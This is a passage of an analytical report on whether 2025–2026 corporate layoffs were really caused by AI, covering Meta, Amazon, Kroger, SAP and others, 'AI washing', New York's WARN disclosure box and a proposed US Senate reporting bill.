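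For comparing the layoffs with this sum, a reasonable assumption is $400,000 a year per person, including salary, bonus, shares, benefits and payroll taxes. Meta's severance provides a rough check. The company set aside $1.18 billion (SiliconANGLE, 2026), or about $147,500 for each of the 8,000 employees. Its terms were 16 weeks of base pay plus two weeks for every year worked (VCPost, 2026), so someone with five years at the company would get 26 weeks. If that were typical, the average base salary would be just under $300,000. The true average is probably lower, since the $1.18 billion may cover more than base pay, but employees also receive shares and bonuses.

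The job titles also suggest that the people Meta laid off were highly paid. Official filings list titles for 4,665 of them. More than 1,400 were managers and nearly 1,000 were software engineers, while fewer than 50 worked in sales, according to 环球网's *Meta 裁员 8000 人，开发岗、管理岗成“重灾区”* (2026), a Chinese report based on Business Insider's figures.

| Assumed yearly cost per person | Saved by 8,000 cuts | Share of $145 billion | Share of $135 billion |
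|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $2.4 billion | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| $400,000 | $3.2 billion | 2.2% | 2.4% |
| $500,000 | $4.0 billion | 2.8% | 3.0% |

The conclusion hardly depends on the assumption about pay. Meta's capital spending from July to September was $34.91 billion, so a saving of $3.2 billion would have covered a little over eight days of it. Including the 6,000 vacancies, which Meta was not yet paying anyone to fill, raises the saving to $5.6 billion, or about 4% of annual capital spending. Even if Meta had dismissed all 75,472 people it employed at the end of June, it would have saved only about $30 billion a year, a little over a fifth of what it is spending on data centres and equipment.

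The saving in 2026 is even smaller. SiliconANGLE notes that most of the people Meta laid off in May were still on its payroll at the end of June. If their pay had stopped on 1 July, Meta would have saved $1.6 billion by the end of the year, or about $0.4 billion after severance.

Meta's advertising business and its lenders are paying for the data centres. Operations brought in $31.86 billion in cash in the second quarter. According to Fortune (2026), Meta also took on $24.9 billion of long-term debt that quarter and bought back none of its own shares, after spending more than $10 billion on buybacks a year earlier. Skipping one quarter of buybacks freed about three times as much money as the layoffs save in a year.

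The cuts could not fund Meta's AI spending, and their main financial purpose was probably to signal restraint. Investors were uneasy about the cost of the AI plans, and a company that is nearly doubling its capital spending has reason to show them that it is careful elsewhere. The cuts can also show managers that they will not get more staff just because the company is investing heavily.

The $3.2 billion a year saved on pay is still noticeable next to Meta's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending. The saving comes to $800 million a quarter, while free cash flow was $784 million in the second quarter and minus $2.12 billion in the third. The saving also offsets a larger share of capital spending in the profit accounts, because a company counts wages as a cost in the year it pays them but spreads the cost of chips and buildings over the years it uses them. If Meta spread $140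 billion evenly over five or six years, it would record a cost of $23 billion to $28 billion a year, and the saved pay would offset 11% to 14% of that.

Meta also had reasons other than money for cutting jobs. According to an internal document described in The Star's *Exclusive-Meta lays out details of May 20 restructuring in internal document* (2026), many parts of the company could now work with smaller teams and fewer layers of management. Many of those laid off were managers, which fits this account.

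Layoffs cannot keep offsetting computing costs that rise faster than the savings, because a company has a limited number of employees to cut. On the April call where Li presented the layoffs as an offset, Meta raised its forecast for capital spending by about $10 billion, roughly three times the yearly saving. Li explained that "we have continued to underestimate our compute needs" (Fortune, 2026). In July Li declined to say what 2027 would cost.

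Google has taken a gentler approach. Since June 2026 it has offered voluntary exit packages to selected employees in Canada, France, Germany, Japan and Switzerland while spending more on AI and cloud computing (Gupta, 2026, *Google expands voluntary buyout offers to five countries amid rising AI costs*). Gupta also mentions that investors are concerned about the spending. Voluntary offers make sense in countries such as France and Germany, where dismissing staff can be slow and expensive. But Google can't know in advance how many employees will accept, and those who can most easily find another job may leave first.

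Layoffs can pay for a significant share of the AI budget at companies that spend far less on computing than Meta or Google. The American design-software maker Autodesk is cutting about 1,000 jobs, 7% of its workforce, to redirect spending to its cloud platform and AI, according to Reuters. If each of those jobs costs $250,000 a year, the cuts free about $250 million a year, enough to employ 500 AI specialists at $500,000 each.

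### When customers use AI instead

People can also lose their jobs because of AI at a company that hardly uses it. Customers discover that an AI system provides what the company sells, perhaps less well but at little or no cost. Sales fall, there is less work to do, and the company cuts staff. Only the volume of work changes in the staffing formula. If contacts fall by 30% because the company has lost customers, it needs 70 agents instead of 100, even though AI has answered none of its calls.

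The American homework-help company Chegg announced 388 job cuts, about 45% of its staff, in October 2025. It blamed the "new realities of AI" and a fall in the number of visitors that Google sends to publishers' websites. Students had paid Chegg for worked answers and explanations, which chatbots now give them for free. Google had begun to show AI-written answers above its search results, so fewer people needed to click on a link.

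Chegg's case is unusually clear because the company named the cause itself, but it is harder to say how much of the decline AI caused. Chegg had grown quickly when the pandemic closed schools and universities, and some of those customers would probably have left anyway. A company in this position may also prefer to blame a new technology rather than its own prices or products.

Tallies can easily miss such cuts. Reuters' February list covered the period of Chegg's announcement but did not include it, and none of the list's notes gives customers' use of AI as the reason for a cut. The list was about companies shifting their investments toward AI, which may explain the omission. Many companies that lose customers to AI will report weak sales, and a count such as Challenger's could classify their cuts under economic conditions or cost-cutting. Counts of AI-attributed cuts may therefore include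 too few jobs of this kind, even if they include too many of others.

Cutting staff to match lower sales helps only if the remaining business can survive. A homework service that lays off the experts who write and check its answers gives students even less reason to pay for it. Sales then fall again, and the company cuts more jobs. A company can sometimes break this cycle by selling its own AI product, but that product may need far fewer people than the old one.

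### When the cuts come before the gains

In the cases above, a company cuts jobs after AI has taken over work, a bill for computing has arrived or customers have left. A company can also act on a forecast. Its managers see what AI can do in a trial, estimate how much of the work it will do in a few years, and set a lower staffing target. People start to leave while the company is still building or buying the tools.

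A company may cut jobs because its budget runs by the year and investors reward savings promised by a specific date. Some managers also believe a team will not change how it works until it has to, and that a smaller team will learn to use AI faster. The risk is that the people who leave are often those who know how the work is done, and the company needs that knowledge to set up the AI and notice when it goes wrong.

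Meta is the best-documented case, though its plan ended early. At a retreat in January 2026, its executives drew up Project OT, a plan to cut some parts of the workforce by as much as 60% and give much of the work to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The News International's *Meta's secret plan to cut 60% of some teams with AI* (2026) describes the plan from internal documents that Reuters had seen. If a team loses 60% of its people but has the same amount of work, AI must take over 60% of that work or each remaining person must produce two and a half times as much.

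Meta cancelled the second wave of layoffs in its plan to replace staff with AI because the agents were not good enough, according to *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026) and *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan* (Shanklin, 2026). Around the start of July, after Meta had laid off the first 8,000 people, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told employees that the agents had not advanced as quickly as the company's leaders expected, according to *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg admits AI strategy 'miscalculated' after 8,000 layoffs* (The News International, 2026).

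The forecast may have been right but too early. In the following quarter Meta (2026) launched Muse Wonder, which Zuckerberg called its first frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available. A plan that failed in the spring might have a better chance with a newer model. But if the forecast comes true a year late, the company's teams are still short of people for that year.

Kroger's case is harder to judge. In October 2026 it announced that it would lay off 3,000 corporate staff over three years. That is less than 1% of its 409,000 employees but about 37% of its corporate staff, who number 8,200 according to *Kroger Cuts 3,000 Corporate Jobs Amid AI Expansion* (Blake, 2026).

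The timing suggests that Kroger based the number of job cuts on a forecast of what AI could do. *Kroger to lay off 3,000 corporate employees over 3 years* (Ott, 2026) reports that the company had outlined its AI strategy only a month earlier. That is too short a time to measure what new tools can do across a head office. In the memo to staff, chief executive Greg Foran wrote that "we need to adopt capabilities", which describes something the company has yet to do.

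Foran also gave a reason that does not depend on AI, complaining in the memo of "more layers, more handoffs and more overhead than we need" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Kroger AI push*). *Kroger plans to cut 3,000 corporate jobs* (Betz, 2026) reports that Kroger is under pressure from Walmart, Amazon and discount chains such as Aldi, and wants to lower its costs and grocery prices. Blake mentions an earlier round of about 1,000 corporate cuts. Foran, who took over in February, might well have cut head office jobs without AI.

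The staffing formula shows roughly how much Kroger is relying on AI. Going from 8,200 people to 5,200 means that either AI has to take over 37% of the work or each remaining person has to produce about 58% more. Removing management layers and handoffs lowers the 37%, because some of the work, such as preparing reports for a manager whose post no longer exists, disappears. If a simpler organisation makes a fifth of the work unnecessary, AI has to take over only about 21% of the rest. Given how fast AI has improved during 2026, that is plausible for office work by late 2029.

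The schedule also lets Kroger delay later cuts if the AI tools work less well than expected. Spread evenly, the cuts come to 1,000 a year, or about 12% of corporate staff in the first year. Meta's plan for its most affected teams left far less room for error. Kroger's plan is only partly a case of cutting early. The company fixed the total before it could know what AI would save, but it doesn't need the full saving for another three years, and part of that saving has little to do with AI.

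In February 2026, British American Tobacco presented an AI-driven productivity programme and warned that jobs would go, but did not say how many, according to Reuters. By October, Reuters' table listed a figure of 5,500 for the company. Waiting to give a number allows a company time to find out what the tools can do, but it leaves staff unsure for months whether they will keep their jobs.

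## Whether AI is the real reason for the cuts

An employer may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, which is called AI washing, or leave AI out of its explanation when AI was the reason. Managers can also cut staff because they expect AI to do the work, and turn out to be wrong. Their stated reason is then true, even though AI hasn't replaced anyone. Critics often count these cuts as AI washing too, which makes the practice look more common than it is.

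### Why a company might blame AI

In a briefing on 7 January 2026, economists at the forecasting firm Oxford Economics suspected that "some firms are trying to dress up layoffs as a good news story", a practice known as AI washing, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction*. The real reason for the cuts would be weak demand or too much hiring in the past. Admitting either tells shareholders that business is poor or that managers misjudged the market, while crediting AI makes the same cut look like progress.

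Oxford Economics supported this suspicion with Challenger's figures. Employers had blamed AI for nearly 55,000 US job cuts in the first eleven months of 2025, or 4.5% of the total, and market and economic conditions for 245,000. These figures show that few employers blamed AI in 2025, but they don't show that those who did were lying. If AI were an attractive excuse, more companies might have used it. The share of cuts blamed on AI has since grown to 21%.

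The firm also argued that if AI were replacing workers on a large scale, output per worker should be growing faster, and generally it wasn't. This is a reasonable test of whether AI is transforming the whole economy, but it is too coarse to test the claims of particular companies. About 160 million people work in the United States, and 55,000 jobs are roughly 0.03% of that. AI could have taken over all of them without visibly affecting national productivity. Ben May, who directs the firm's global economic research, accepted that there was "anecdotal evidence" of job losses in vulnerable sectors, ITPro reports.

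Surveys of executives come closer to the decisions themselves. Tom Davenport, a professor who studies how companies use technology, and Laks Srinivasan surveyed 1,006 executives around the world for *Harvard Business Review*. They asked about cuts made in anticipation of AI and cuts that followed its actual use. Work Forward's *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy* gives the main results:

| What the executives reported | Share |
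|---|---|
| Low to moderate staff cuts in anticipation of AI | 39% |
| Large staff cuts in anticipation of AI | 21% |
| Hiring fewer people in anticipation of AI | 29% |
| Large staff cuts because of AI already in use | 2% |

The fair comparison is 21% with 2%, or about ten to one, because both figures cover only large cuts. The 60% total of the first two rows also includes smaller ones. These are shares of executives, not jobs, but the gap is wide, and executives have less reason to impress anyone in a survey than in a public announcement. The gap suggests that most large cuts connected with AI came before the technology could do the work, though not that the executives invented the connection.

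Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, told Fortune that headlines attribute job cuts to AI, but the companies' announcements say they expect AI to cover the work. The companies "hadn't done it," he said. "They're just hoping." He thinks companies write this because they believe investors want to hear it.

Many companies were still at an early stage of adopting AI. The consulting firm Oliver Wyman found that 67% were mainly planning or piloting AI, according to Tom's Hardware, and 53% of chief executives thought it too early to judge the return on their AI spending, up from 41% a year before. The research firm Gartner surveyed 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. About 80% of the companies had reduced their workforce, but the reductions did not correlate with a higher return on investment, as Angelo (2026) reports. If AI were already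 doing the work of the people who left, the companies that made cuts should have seen higher returns, though some may not have had enough time.

### How investors respond

The argument that companies are AI washing assumes that investors like to hear about AI. Shares in Block and Cisco did rise sharply after they announced their cuts and new strategies, according to a Financial Times article in The Irish Times (2026). Broader comparisons are much less favourable.

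*Goldman Sachs expects layoffs to keep rising* (Clifford, 2025) reports that analysts at the bank matched 2025 layoff announcements with company accounts and share prices. Most of the recent increase in announcements came from companies that gave what the analysts called benign reasons, such as restructuring driven by automation. Such news had tended to lift share prices in the past, but these companies' shares fell by an average of 2%. Their capital spending, debt and interest costs had also grown faster than those of others in their industries, and their profits had grown more slowly. The analysts concluded that investors didn't believe the benign reasons and that the companies may really have needed to save money. That fits AI washing, but the capital spending may have been on AI, in which case AI was still part of the reason for the cuts.

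The Financial Times looked at layoff announcements over the year to August 2026. Share prices rose the day after fewer than half of them, close to what chance would produce. Over the next 30 trading days, shares in companies that had cited AI did almost 10% worse than the Nasdaq, an American share index with many technology companies. The layoffs need not explain that gap. Many of the companies that cited AI were software companies whose shares had already fallen because investors feared competition from AI, and the index includes companies that profit from the AI boom.

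The television channel CNBC followed 23 large American companies that had explicitly tied layoffs to AI. By 15 May 2026, shares in 13 of them had fallen by an average of about 25% since the day of the announcement, according to Briefs. That average leaves out the other ten companies, so it is a poor measure of how the whole group performed. Salesforce shares, for example, had fallen by roughly 32% since September 2025, when many other software shares also did badly.

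None of these comparisons shows how the same company's shares would have moved if it had blamed weak sales. They might have fallen further. Managers also act on what they expect investors to like, and they can be wrong. But a manager who followed the market in 2026 had less and less reason to think that mentioning AI would lift the share price. Employers still attributed far more cuts to AI than in 2025. Either they were trying to impress someone other than investors, or AI was more often the real reason. AI systems improved so much during the year that findings about cuts made in 2025 may no longer hold.

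In August, Carl-Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at the University of Oxford, told the Financial Times that he had still seen no compelling evidence that these companies were automating much work. He said many of the cuts were meant to "impress" investors.

### Why a company might keep quiet about AI

A company also has good reasons to hide AI's part in job cuts. One is that it needs employees to explain their work and to correct and report the software's mistakes, and they are less likely to help if they think the software will replace them. A strategist whom Oracle had laid off told the Financial Times that staff felt pressured to use AI and had been training their own replacement.

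Researchers writing in Fortune (2026) found signs that this resentment harms companies. They combined millions of employee reviews with company accounts and hundreds of AI investments and layoff announcements. Job cuts attributed to AI worsened employees' attitudes to the technology, and those attitudes were among the best predictors of how productive a company was when it used AI. Managers who know this have a reason to describe such cuts as a reorganisation instead.

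Customers may object as well. The Swedish payments company Klarna had boasted that AI could replace workers, but in May 2025 it ended an AI-driven hiring freeze. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said customers needed to know that "there will always be a human if you want". A company that cuts support staff without mentioning AI avoids having to give such assurances.

Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill* (2025) notes that politicians of both American parties have also taken an interest. Companies that attribute layoffs to AI can face questions from lawmakers, unions and journalists that they rarely face when they cite "simplifying our structure". In Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025), Sarah Rodehorst, who runs the HR software company, describes "real reputational risk" in attributing a layoff to AI.

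Often a company doesn't have to give a reason for cutting jobs, because it can shrink through attrition. Suppose 10% of a company's 10,000 employees leave each year and it replaces only half of them. After three years it has about 8,570 employees, and more than 1,400 jobs have gone without a layoff, a legal notice or a press release. A tally of announcements wouldn't include those jobs, and nobody outside the company would know if AI had made it possible to leave them unfilled.

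Lisa Simon, chief economist at the workforce data company Revelio Labs, told the Financial Times that AI enabled much of the decline in hiring, because people could do a little more with less, but that she didn't find the big layoff announcements credible. Companies could therefore be exaggerating AI's part in the cuts they announce while AI removes other jobs that they never mention.

A survey by the business magazine Chief Executive supports the idea that companies are making many small, unannounced cuts. Respondents at 31% of the companies said using AI had already led them to reduce headcount, and AI was the third most common reason for cutting frontline staff in 2025. This is compatible with the 2% in Davenport and Srinivasan's survey because that survey covers only large cuts.

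Direct evidence that a company concealed its reasons for job cuts is rare, because it would have to come from inside the company. The closest example is Meta, which said publicly that its layoffs helped to offset investment. That may have been true, but Project OT, Meta's internal plan to rely on AI agents, shows that the explanation was incomplete.

### Amazon's changing explanations

Amazon's statements over eighteen months show how hard it is to tell exaggeration from concealment. On 17 June 2025, chief executive Andy Jassy wrote to employees that Amazon would need fewer people for some jobs and more for others (Fortune, 2025). He expected the corporate workforce to shrink overall in the next few years because of "efficiency gains from using AI extensively across the company" (CRN, *Amazon Layoffs*).

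Four months later, on 28 October, Amazon announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts. In a message to staff that Amazon published, personnel chief Beth Galetti wrote about removing layers of management, reducing bureaucracy and "shifting resources" to the company's biggest bets. She then explained why a company that was doing well should cut jobs, starting with AI, which she called "the most transformative technology we've seen since the Internet". She argued that AI let companies innovate faster, so Amazon had to be leaner to keep up, but she did not write that AI was doing the work of the people who were leaving.

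Two days after that, Jassy told investors that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now, at least", according to Axios' *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI* (2025). He said they weren't really about money either. He attributed them to culture, saying Amazon had grown so fast that it ended up with too many people and too many layers.

On 28 January 2026 Galetti announced another 16,000 cuts, and this time she gave only the organisational reasons, "reducing layers, increasing ownership, and removing bureaucracy". ARY News' *Amazon axes 16,000 jobs as it pushes AI* quotes this under a headline about AI. It also reports that Amazon had blamed the October cuts on AI and corporate culture, and had at other times blamed over-hiring during the pandemic. The two rounds together removed nearly a tenth of Amazon's roughly 350,000 corporate jobs, according to HR Dive.

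Amazon made smaller cuts later in the year. In July it eliminated jobs in its AGI group and told CRN that it was "sharpening" its focus (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report*). In October it cut hundreds of jobs in its retail business, including jobs in customer service, seller support and retail engineering (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit*).

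Amazon's latest cuts came on 1 December 2026 and affected hundreds of people, mostly in retail and personnel. Spokesperson Brad Glasser said the company had adjusted some teams because "this structure will better enable us to deliver on our priorities" (KIRO 7, *Amazon lays off hundreds of corporate employees*, 2026). In that statement, he mentioned neither AI nor the pandemic. *Amazon Layoffs Hit Hundreds as Company Says AI Isn't to Blame* (Grace L., 2026) adds that Amazon has denied that the cuts are linked to AI spending and wants to undo the bureaucracy that built up during its pandemic hiring boom.

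These statements don't contradict each other outright, because Jassy was talking about the next few years in June 2025 and about the present in October. Good evidence also supports Amazon's own explanation. Jassy had called for a flatter organisation in 2024, well before his memo on AI. CRN puts corporate layoffs since he took over in mid-2021 at 57,000. About 27,000 of those came outside the two large rounds, so Amazon had reasons other than AI to cut office staff.

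But Jassy denied only that AI was already doing the work in October 2025. Amazon may still have been making room for spending on AI, which is one way to read Galetti's "shifting resources", or managers may have found it easier to give up posts they expected AI to make unnecessary. Jassy had predicted a smaller workforce because of AI, and he probably had that prediction in mind when he approved 14,000 cuts four months later. Most likely, Amazon did want fewer layers, and AI influenced how many jobs it cut. There is more reason to suspect that AI drove the cuts of October 2026, because AI is good at answering customers and sellers, and "not right now" was by then a year old.

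Amazon's case is the reverse of AI washing. The company denies that AI caused its January cut of 16,000 jobs, which makes up about a sixth of the October total in Reuters' table. If Amazon is right, those jobs should not be counted as AI-linked layoffs.

### New York's checkbox

Since March 2025, New York State has required employers filing WARN notices to state whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. It was the first American state to do so, according to Bloomberg Tax's *New York State Seeks Data on Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025). Employers that tick the box must then select the technology, such as AI or robots (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025).

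By February 2026 more than 160 companies had filed notices, and none had ticked the box for AI. They included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, all of which have discussed adopting AI tools, according to HR Grapevine's *WARN filings* (2026). The National Law Review also found that no company had ticked the box in the first year, and suggested that either AI wasn't contributing to mass layoffs in New York or businesses weren't reporting it.

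A rough calculation makes the first explanation look doubtful. AI accounted for 4.5% of US job cuts in Challenger's figures for 2025. If it had played a part at the same share of the 160 companies, about seven should have ticked the box. The comparison is imperfect, because the 4.5% is a share of jobs and a few large employers may account for most of it. But zero is still surprisingly low when so many companies were telling investors about AI and efficiency.

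A third possible explanation for the empty boxes is the question's wording. Gutstein and Uddin describe the follow-up question as being about technologies that the employer has "implemented". An employer cutting jobs because it expects AI to do the work next year has implemented nothing yet, and could leave the box empty in good faith. So could an employer that is cutting wages to pay for data centres, or one whose customers have switched to a chatbot. Davenport and Srinivasan found that large cuts in anticipation of AI were far more common than large cuts after its use, so the wording could explain many of the empty boxes.

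The form also misses many job cuts. According to SHRM, an association of personnel managers, New York employers with at least 50 full-time staff must file a notice if they lay off 250 people, or at least 25 who make up a third of the workforce at one site. A company that lays off 150 of the 600 people at an office therefore doesn't have to file, and attrition never requires a notice.

### The proposal in the US Senate

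Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a broader federal bill, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, on 5 November 2025. It would require federal agencies, listed companies and some private companies to report to the Department of Labor every quarter, according to TechRadar's *New US Senate bill calls for agencies and companies to be forced*. The department would publish the results.

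According to PRIA's summary, the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* would require employers to count hires, retraining and unfilled positions connected with AI, as well as layoffs. The unfilled positions matter most here because counting them would capture some of the jobs lost through attrition. Counting hires would also show whether a company that cut 1,000 jobs because of AI had created 400 others for the same reason.

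The bill has made little progress. The latest action listed on the bill tracker wtfvote.us' *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* is its referral to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on the day it was introduced. It will lapse if it doesn't pass before the present Congress ends in early January 2027. Warner has also sought better data without a new law. In March 2026 he urged the Department of Labor, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau to collect and publish more data on AI and jobs, according to Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026).

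### Why a ticked box can't settle the cause

Even complete and honest answers would leave the cause of many cuts uncertain. AI caused a job cut only if the company would have kept the job without AI, and nobody can observe what the company would have done in that case. This is hardest to judge when several things change at once.

Take a company that needs 1,000 people for its present work. Its sales fall by 10%, and in the same year AI takes over 10% of the work that remains. The number of people it needs depends on which of these changes happen:

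| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sales unchanged | 1,000 | 900 |
| Sales down 10% | 900 | 810 |

The company cuts 190 jobs. Without AI it would have cut 100, so AI added 90. Without the fall in sales it would also have cut 100, all of them because of AI. The company can truthfully tick the box for AI, but recording all 190 jobs as lost to AI would roughly double AI's effect, and recording them all under weak sales would overstate the effect of sales by the same amount.

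The person who fills in the form may not know the cause either. A board sets a savings target, department heads decide which posts to cut, and a personnel officer or lawyer completes the notice months before people leave. Each of them could give a different reason. A company can also engage in AI washing on the form itself, ticking the box to match what it has told investors. Unless the state checks the answers against other records, it is collecting the same kind of statement that companies make in press releases, but from employers who have more to lose by mentioning AI.

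### What evidence would tell a true AI cut from a false one

A company that says AI has replaced workers should first be able to name the software, the date it went into use and the share of cases it completes without a person. That date must be no later than the layoffs. A chatbot licence or a successful trial is not enough. Salesforce offers fairly good evidence. When it cut 4,000 customer support jobs in September 2025, it credited Agentforce, its own AI product, with replacing some of its support engineers. Kroger's month-old AI strategy is much weaker evidence.

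If AI has replaced the workers, output should hold steady with fewer people. For a support department, that means solving the same number of problems without longer waits or more repeat calls. Output could also hold steady because the company moved the work to contractors or another country, or customer numbers could have fallen, so both need to be ruled out. The best comparison is with a similar department that didn't get the software. A drop in output doesn't prove that the company lied, because the research in Fortune suggests that layoffs can make the remaining staff less productive with AI even if the software works.

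Which departments lose jobs is also evidence of whether AI is the reason. If AI answers customers' questions, the support department should shrink much more than the legal or property departments. An equal percentage cut in every department looks more like a budget target. If a company wants fewer layers of management, as Amazon says it does, managers should make up an unusually large share of those who leave. Other cuts end a project rather than automate it. In January 2026, Meta cut about 1,000 jobs in its metaverse division, which builds virtual worlds, because it was moving money to AI devices.

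Finally, the company should not have to hire people again for the same work. Klarna's return to hiring counts against its earlier claims, though perhaps only in part, because Siemiatkowski attributed it to customers wanting the option of a human, not to a failure of the software. Outsiders can look for rehiring in job advertisements, but the work may return under new job titles or go to outside contractors. They may also have to wait until demand recovers, because a company that cuts staff while sales are weak can manage with fewer people whether or not its AI works.

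A cut that passes all four tests is very probably a case of AI replacing workers. A cut that fails them may still be linked to AI, because the tests apply only where AI is supposed to have taken over the work. When the Australian software company Atlassian cut 1,600 jobs in March 2026, it said this would "self-fund further investment in AI". That could be true even if AI had automated none of the work. The company's budgets would show whether it had decided on the AI spending before it set the number of job cuts, and whether the money it saved on pay went to AI.

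## What happens to the jobs after an announcement

When a company announces 5,000 job cuts, its board has usually approved a savings target, but managers still have to decide which posts to cut. The company then consults employees or gives them notice, invites volunteers to leave, moves some people to other jobs and dismisses others. The number of people who leave can change at every step, and the company may later hire again.

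| Step | Fewer people leave if | More people leave if |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the posts | Departments can't spare as many as the board hoped | The board raises the savings target |
| Consultation or notice | Employee representatives or a tribunal case lead the company to withdraw cuts | Staff who were never at risk get nervous and look elsewhere |
| Voluntary exits | Too few people accept, and the company decides against dismissals | More people accept than the company planned for |
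| Transfers and retraining | Other departments have suitable vacancies | The new job is far away or worse paid, so people resign |
| Dismissals | Ordinary resignations have already emptied some of the posts | Too few people have left voluntarily |

### Notice in the United States, negotiation in Germany

In the United States, most employers with at least 100 staff must send the authorities and the workers or their union a WARN notice 60 days before a mass layoff. They don't have to negotiate over whether the cuts are necessary, and federal law doesn't require severance pay. Many companies tell people to stop work at once but pay them until the notice period ends. For the people Meta laid off on 20 May 2026, 60 days would have ended on 19 July, which is probably why most were still on its payroll at the end of June.

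A WARN notice comes late in the process, so its number is usually firmer than a press release's. But some of the people it covers may return to work. Blake used these notices to list December 2026 layoffs. Two of the largest entries are temporary layoffs in Laurel, Maryland, of 803 people at Dreyer's and 357 at Full Steam Staffing. Both start on 20 December, and together they make up more than a quarter of the jobs on the list. Full Steam dated its notice 17 November, only 33 days before the layoffs, but the 60-day notice rule generally doesn't apply to layoffs of six months or less.

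In Germany, most large companies have a works council elected by the employees. Before a large job cut, the employer has to negotiate with the council over how to carry it out and what compensation to pay. The council can't forbid the cut, but it can delay it and make it more expensive. An employer that dismisses people for business reasons must also take account of their age, years of service and dependants, which protects older, long-serving staff. If the company wants those people to leave, it usually has to pay them enough to go willingly, so large German firms often rely on buyouts.

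Negotiations can also change the size of the cut. The number of job cuts in SAP's reported November 2026 plan could still change after talks with labour representatives, who have already won a job guarantee in Germany through 2028, according to *SAP ‘continuously reviews its organization’ as 10,000 job cuts loom* (Dina, 2026).

### SAP's 2024 restructuring

SAP announced its previous restructuring in January 2024, saying it would affect about 8,000 positions and cost around €2 billion. The company wanted to have more people working on AI products and to gain "AI-driven efficiencies" in its own operations, so a tally of AI-linked cuts could have included all 8,000. But SAP expected voluntary departures and retraining to cover most of the positions. It also expected to end the year with about as many employees as it started with, because it would hire in areas where it wanted to grow.

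The terms for Germany followed in April. Eurofound's *SAP, Internal restructuring in World* (2024), an entry in an EU agency's restructuring database, puts the planned cuts there at about 2,600 positions, out of about 4,100 in Europe. That left roughly 3,900 for the rest of the world. SAP agreed with employee representatives to aim its voluntary leave programme in Germany at people over 55.

More employees wanted to leave than SAP had planned for. In July it raised the number of positions to between 9,000 and 10,000, according to Eurofound because many employees were willing to accept the offer. SAP's *Form 6-K* (2024), a filing with the American stock market regulator, supports that explanation, attributing €0.6 billion of extra restructuring expenses in the second quarter mainly to the good response to the company's voluntary programmes. By December the number of positions in Germany had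 reached nearly 3,500, about a third more than in April, while the worldwide number had grown by a quarter at most.

SAP could have turned some volunteers away, but it had a financial reason to accept them. It raised its target for 2025 operating profit by €0.2 billion because of the larger programme. PYMNTS's *SAP* reports that chief executive Christian Klein told investors the company was "rehiring only for the skill sets we need". Morale seems to have suffered. In the same July filing, SAP lowered its forecast for its employee engagement index from 76–80% to 70–74%.

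The programme ended in the first quarter of 2025, as planned, and cost about €3.2 billion, according to SAP (2025). Dina puts the final number of positions affected at about 10,000. That is about €320,000 per position, compared with €250,000 in the original plan. The cost per person who left must have been higher, because the 10,000 include people SAP retrained and kept. Meta's severance bill per person in 2026 was less than half of SAP's cost per position.

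SAP first expected the programme to add about €0.5 billion to its operating profit in 2025, and raised this to €0.7 billion when it expanded the programme. If the gain stays the same every year, the programme will take four to five years to pay for itself. A company that needs money for AI next year would gain little from a programme like this.

The total number of employees barely changed:

| End of | SAP employees (full-time equivalents) | Change over the quarter |
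|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 108,133 | |
| June 2024 | 105,315 | −2,818 |
| September 2024 | 107,583 | +2,268 |
| December 2024 | 109,121 | +1,538 |
| March 2025 | 108,187 | −934 |

The March 2024 figure is a fair starting point because the programme in Germany began only in April. A year later, SAP had 54 more employees. SAP had expected to complete its purchase of WalkMe, a software company, in the third quarter, so some of the rise in the autumn probably came from WalkMe's staff. Even so, SAP must have hired thousands of people while thousands of others left.

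SAP carried out its plan to cut about 10,000 jobs in full, but its total headcount held steady, as the company had said from the start that it would. The make-up of the workforce did change. Many of those who left the German offices were over 55, and the steady total doesn't mean that any of them found another job.

### Cuts that companies took back

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that an AI "voice bot", which talks to customers on the phone, would replace 45 customer service jobs, but it withdrew the cut within weeks. The bank had said the bot was reducing the number of calls. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* reports that staff said calls were increasing and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

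In August the bank backed down and told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that the 45 roles were not redundant after all and that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". It apologised and let the employees keep their jobs, move to another job in the bank or leave with redundancy pay, so some of the 45 may still have left.

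The bank didn't say outright that calls had increased, but the growth the union described would explain the mistake. The reversal was also small, since the 45 jobs were less than 2% of the bank's 2,400 contact centre staff. Campbell (2025) reports in *CBA backs down on AI-induced job cuts* that the bank originally planned to cut 90 roles, twice as many as it restored.

The bank also kept cutting jobs. In 2026 it announced that it would cut 176 technology and engineering roles and denied that the work was going overseas, according to iTnews' *CBA to cut 176 technology and engineering roles*. It had already been hiring more than 100 software engineers in India in 2025, months after it dismissed hundreds of workers in Australia. Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026) reports another round of cuts, which the union called "savage".

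Klarna only partly reversed its move to AI customer service. In February 2024, the company said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. After ending its hiring freeze in May 2025, it rehired some of its former service staff, Information Age reports. The chatbot stayed in use, so the returning staff probably handle only some of the work that the 700 agents would have done.

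Meta cancelled a second wave of layoffs before announcing a number, so no tally needed correcting.

### Cuts alongside hiring

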